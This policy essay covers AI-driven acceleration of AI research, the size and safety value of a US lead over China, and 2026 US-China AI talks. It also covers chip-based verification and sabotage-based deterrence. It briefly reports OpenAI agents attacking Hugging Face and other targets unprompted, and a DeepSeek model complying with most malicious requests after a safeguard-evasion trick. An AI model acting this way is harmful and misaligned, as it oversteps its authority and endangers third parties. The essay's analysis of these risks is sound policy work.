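The value of a few months' lead depends largely on how much AI speeds up its own improvement. The most detailed public evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

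The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR also says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

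If the estimate is right, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's abilities depend on both its training compute and the quality of the methods. If abilities are improving twice as fast while training compute grows at the same rate as before, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast.

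Better methods require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress rises with the square root of the work, so for progress to have risen two to three times, the work must have grown four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

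Tadepalli (2026) gives AI less of the credit in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He argues that a company whose researchers have more ideas will also give them more chips to test those ideas. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. After counting the extra chips, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. His account makes runaway self-improvement seem further off, but it strengthens the case that chip controls work, because a rival with good AI researchers and few chips would fall behind.

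Evidence from daily work points the same way as METR's report but is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributes per day, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes shows the typical researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This spending reflects how much the researchers used AI but doesn't measure what they achieved with it.

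Full self-improvement has not happened yet. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to keep progress from speeding up further over the next year. Cotra explains that progress could still slow because each improvement is harder to find than the last, so AI must help more and more just to maintain the new pace.

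A lead could grow because the follower is short of compute. Faster progress alone would not necessarily lengthen it, since the follower can also speed up once it has similar models. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead and takes 12 months to complete the next stage of research. At Parrack's ratio, a Chinese laboratory would take about 23 months for the same work, and the lead would grow to about 17 months, which is within the range Anthropic thinks possible.

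The calculation assumes that the follower cannot copy anything. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier despite having less compute for years, which suggests that distillation and published research have made up much of the difference. Parrack warns that an American lead is an illusion if China can steal or distil it overnight.

However, self-improvement may make distillation harder, because a company can use its best model for its own research without selling access to it, which prevents rivals from collecting the model's answers. Companies already withhold models to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer when the data include its unreleased models. Rivals could still steal the model, so the security of a few companies' computers could matter as much to the size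 of the lead as the number of chips China has.

Even a lead of 17 months would be decisive only if it let one side do something the other could not prevent. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* whether an advantage works outside benchmarks, defeats the other side's defences and lasts beyond the next release. His example is cyberattacks that the victim can neither detect nor recover from. Drones require minerals, factories and trained soldiers as well as good models, and China is strong in manufacturing. A long lead in models would therefore probably become decisive in computer networks well before it did on a battlefield.

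### Whether a large lead makes development safer

Anthropic argues that a close race would be dangerous because companies would release models sooner and test them less, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting past safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also supports a longer American lead to gain time for managing risks.

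Ding is not convinced that a large lead produces safer AI, and cites *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race to build AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s builds the AI first. The winner's s is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

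When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With e at 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 a 40% chance. This part of the model supports Anthropic's argument, since a leader with a large lead can be careful without being overtaken.

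Lower enmity also reduces the risk. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60% if e falls from 1 to 0.5. Warnings that a rival's success would be catastrophic may therefore make a race more dangerous, even if they also persuade a government to defend its lead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's most surprising result is that the danger tends to increase as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table applies their model to two teams with an enmity of 1. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, and a higher maximum means that skill matters more in the race relative to cutting corners.

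| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, maximum capability 1 | Chance of disaster, maximum capability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know its position has no particular reason to take extra risks. Once both teams' capabilities are known, a leader that is far ahead can be more careful about safety, but one that is barely ahead must give up almost all safety to stay in front. Narrow leads are more common than wide ones when capabilities are random, so knowing both capabilities makes the race more dangerous on average.

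The result weakens when the rivals are less hostile. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. Disaster is still least likely when neither team knows either capability.

American and Chinese laboratories know a good deal about each other's released AI systems from public tests, but much less about unreleased ones. Under the model, frequent rankings showing China just behind could encourage both sides to take risks. The model does not cover information about safety measures, which might reassure a rival without revealing how capable a system is.

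The number of competitors also affects how dangerous a race is. Ding quotes the finding that, when teams know only their own capability, adding teams increases the danger if skill counts for little but can reduce it if skill counts for a lot. Chip controls could remove Chinese laboratories from the race, but several American companies would remain. If each is only weeks ahead of the next, even a long national lead would leave them little room for caution.

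The model also allows the losing side only one response, cutting its own safety, though a government has others. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the companies' work before the advantage became permanent. Chinese leaders could therefore see an American lead as a reason to act quickly, even if it gives Americans time to be careful.

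A long lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it for that purpose. Parrack suggests that the United States could match China's pace of research with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. Amodei has proposed a slowdown within the limits of the American lead. Anthropic's better scenario includes no such slowdown, and the American lead is still growing in 2028.

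## Agreements, verification and deterrence between rival states

A country that leads in AI can slow down only until its rival catches up, unless the rival slows down too. A joint slowdown would need an agreement between governments that distrust each other, so each would want proof that the other was complying. In 2026 the United States and China resumed official talks on AI, but they have not agreed to limit it.

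### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration did not say at first whether it would continue talking to China about AI, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

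Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected discussions to begin within eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*). But the two sides signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

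The first session took place in September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the United States proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments published the results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the same commitments from a White House fact sheet, which calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The published commitments do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The two militaries also promised to conclude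 a memorandum on crisis communication. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

In public, Trump was rejecting limits on AI. He told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme" to control it. On the morning of the summit he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

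The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he promised APEC's leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026), but also told them that the risks needed careful management (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). These statements are consistent if he would accept a deal with China but not a global regulator.

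The next day Bessent said the presidents had also reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions. In one, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose a single target by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

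| Subject | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September | White House fact sheet | Official list of results |
| Minimum guardrails, November | Trump's television interview | Not in the official account |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent's television interview | Not in the official account |

China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), says only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Beijing could deny both November understandings without contradicting anything it has published.

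The incident channel is the most concrete result, and it could prevent a dangerous mistake. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets without being told to. If they had attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might have taken the accident for an American cyberattack. But the channel helps only if someone answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

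### China's position on rules and restrictions

In official documents, China calls for global rules on AI and opposes restrictions on technology. Its 2025 action plan, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". That July, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework with broad consensus as soon as possible, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. MIRI also quotes an official statement that people must always be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

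China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, opposes both exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. This position is plainly aimed at American chip controls. Beijing has not applied it consistently, since it restricts rare earth exports and has drafted export controls on its own AI.

In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

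China gives up little by calling for sharing while it is behind in chips, so these calls are weak evidence that it would accept limits on itself. Its institutions are also not ready to enforce such limits. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's AI safety association represents the country abroad and advises the government, but does not appear to be set up to test frontier models.

A requirement of "human control" does not rule out AI surveillance, because a surveillance system meets that standard if police officers control it. None of the commitments that the two governments published in 2026 limits how a state may use AI on its own people. A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors could even help an authoritarian government, because dissidents are non-state actors.

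### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes something much more ambitious than an incident channel. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly, so that safety research can keep up. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident changed his mind. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

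1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

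Anthropic has committed itself to the first step. In Part 2, published in November, Amodei reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators across the industry. The law would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

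Amodei suggested a more gradual route to global coordination at the Security Council in September. Roytburg reports that he would begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and after that a global alert system. She also notes that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing requirements that Anthropic and OpenAI favour.

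Supporters of chip controls often argue that democracies can slow down only if China is slowed too. How long an American lead would last during a slowdown depends on China's pace. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and cut their pace by half. If Chinese laboratories match the old American pace, they catch up in 12 months. If controls hold them to three-quarters of that pace, they take 24 months. If they also slow to half that pace, they never catch up.

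Democracies could therefore slow down for about a year without China's cooperation, if they were willing to use up their lead. A longer slowdown would require slowing China too. The calculation also assumes that Chinese laboratories make progress independently. If they rely on distillation as heavily as Anthropic believes, they would have less to copy during an American slowdown, and the lead would last longer.

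### How governments could check an agreement

An agreement might limit the size of training runs, the number of chips in one place or the use of AI to build better AI. No single method could verify compliance with all of these limits, and the methods in the table differ greatly in how ready they are for use.

| Method | What it can detect | How a state might evade it | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
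| Location checks on chips | Chips that have left their registered country | Disconnect the chips or use ones without the feature | Working software, optional for customers |
| Usage records on chips | Large undeclared training runs | Tamper with the records or use older chips | Research designs |
| Inspection of data centres | The number and type of chips at a known site | Build an undeclared site | Long used in arms control, untried between states for AI |
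| Satellite and power data | Large data centres | Spread the chips over many small sites | In use now |
| Embedded evaluators | How a company trains and tests its models | Run a separate secret project | New in American companies, untried across borders |

A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. If the reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because a signal cannot travel more than 3,000 kilometres round trip in that time. The main island of Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing the chip's secret key.

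In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-verification software that customers could choose to install on its chips. The software would help enforce export controls, but it does not identify who is using a chip. For example, a chip could stay in Malaysia, where it is registered, and still train a model for a company in Shanghai.

Usage records would address that problem. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they are processing. The developer would declare its training runs, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints on a random sample of chips matched the declaration. If a secret run used a fraction f of the chips and left a fingerprint on each, an inspector who sampled n chips would find at least one from the run with a probability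 of about 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a run on 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would give a 95% chance of detection. The method works only on chips the inspectors know about.

Other designs would make a chip stop working unless it received a fresh licence, or prevent it from joining a large cluster. These could enforce a limit as well as detect a breach. But the hardware would have to resist tampering by a government that has the chip in its possession, which is much harder than stopping an ordinary thief.

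Inspectors could count chips and examine how a data centre connects them. The host would worry that the inspectors might steal model weights or trade secrets, so an agreement would have to restrict what they could see. It would also have to cover undeclared sites.

Satellites can help find large data centres, which need big buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations. Epoch AI already tracks major American ones using satellite images and public permits. Smaller sites are easier to miss. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 would need only 3 to 4 megawatts, no more than many factories use.

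Agreements that limit the size of training runs will become less effective as training becomes more efficient. A run that needs 100,000 chips today draws 150 to 200 megawatts. If the compute required halves every eight months, as researchers have estimated for language models, an equally capable model would need only about 12,500 chips and 19 to 25 megawatts two years from now. A fixed limit would allow more capable models every year, and a limit lowered to prevent this would become harder to verify.

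Embedded evaluators are the only people on the list who could see better training methods or self-improvement as they happen. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. But few governments would let a rival's evaluators into their leading laboratories, because the access they need for their work would also let them spy.

Each country could instead use its own evaluators and exchange the results. This would work less well for China. If a company suppressed an American evaluator's report, the evaluator could go to a newspaper, a court or Congress, while a Chinese evaluator who exposed a secret state project would risk prison. An agreement with an authoritarian state therefore has to rely more on chips, inspections and satellites, which reveal little of what matters inside a laboratory.

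The understanding on military AI would be even harder to verify, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other.

### Whether chip controls help or hinder agreement

Critics object that chip controls undermine the cooperation that verification needs. The most practical difficulty is that controls may leave the United States and China using different chips. A location check or usage record built into Nvidia's chips would cover both countries if Chinese laboratories used them too. If controls push those laboratories towards Huawei's chips, China would have to build similar features into its own chips and let Americans confirm that they worked.

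Trust is a problem even with shared hardware. Chinese officials have questioned Nvidia about hidden features in its H20 chip, so they would probably not welcome an American monitoring device in every server. A design that both countries could inspect would reduce this fear, but it would take years to develop, and neither government has publicly committed to it.

Supporters of controls reply that a lead gives the United States bargaining power. Washington could offer to sell more chips in return for inspections, and China would have a reason to accept limits that also slowed the United States. Cold War history supports part of this argument, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear treaties while the Western embargo remained in force.

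The events of 2026 are only weak evidence that a state can restrict a rival's access to chips and still reach agreements with it on AI. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety. The controls did not prevent talks, but the talks required very little of either side. Allowing inspectors into data centres would require much more trust than an incident channel does.

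Chips may also be worth less in a bargain than supporters assume. AsiaOne reports Bessent as saying that China had placed few orders for the H200, which it is allowed to buy under licence, while it builds its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. If he is right about both, Beijing is willing to give up computing power now to avoid depending on America later, and offering H200s will win few concessions. Offering better chips might win more, but it would give away more of the lead that the controls protect.

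A weaker state can also refuse a deal that would make its weakness permanent, as the Soviet Union did when it rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. A limit that froze American and Chinese AI at present levels would favour the United States. China would probably want the right to catch up first, or relief from the chip controls, so Washington can use its bargaining power only by giving something up.

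### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a way to restrain rival states that cannot reach an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly led Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that a state could dominate the others if it alone had superintelligence. A state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to stop a state from building it.

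*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state would monitor its rivals' AI projects through its intelligence services. If one seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, the state could secretly disrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. Because every power knows this, none should risk trying for dominance.

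Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. The last measure would use many of the same tools as an arms agreement.

The strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation, which is aimed mainly at terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips, protect the weights of the most capable models and encourage companies to block malicious use. The strategy distinguishes technical tasks with clear solutions, such as adding location checks to chips, from problems that keep changing, such as enforcing export controls and confirming that old chips have been scrapped.

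Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to have frontier AI, and their strategy of mutual sabotage is meant to stop any country from using it to dominate others, rather than to keep it away from authoritarian states. They also warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime "unshakable". Mutual sabotage might keep such a regime from ruling the world, which on Caplan's estimates would greatly reduce the danger of lasting world totalitarianism. It would not help people already living under the regime, because their rulers could use AI against them without threatening any other power.

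Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that the deterrence would be stable. One difficulty is knowing when to act, because AI improves gradually and a decisive breakthrough, unlike a missile launch, might look like an ordinary software project. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely even though METR had access to the company's internal data, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know much less.

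Sabotage may also fail. A state can spread its computing over many sites, protect them and keep copies of its models elsewhere, and its researchers would survive the loss of a building. If a rival had a 70% chance of detecting a secret project and a 60% chance of stopping it once detected, the project would have a 58% chance of going ahead. A government that expected to gain permanent dominance might accept those odds. Nuclear deterrence is stronger because retaliation is close to certain and far more destructive than sabotage.

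However, even a 42% chance of losing the project would deter many governments, and Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 showed that such buildings are vulnerable. But Iran was already at war, and it struck countries without nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could start a nuclear war, so rivals may not believe the threat. If they do, they may strike early, before the other side can protect its sites. Openness about data centres could prevent a strike based on a false alarm, but it would also give an attacker a list of targets.

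Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with using chip controls to build a long American lead. Anthropic wants that lead to reach 12 to 24 months, so that democracies can shape how the world uses AI. Under MAIM, a lead of that size in superintelligence would provoke an attack, unless the United States could convince China that it would not use the lead to dominate.
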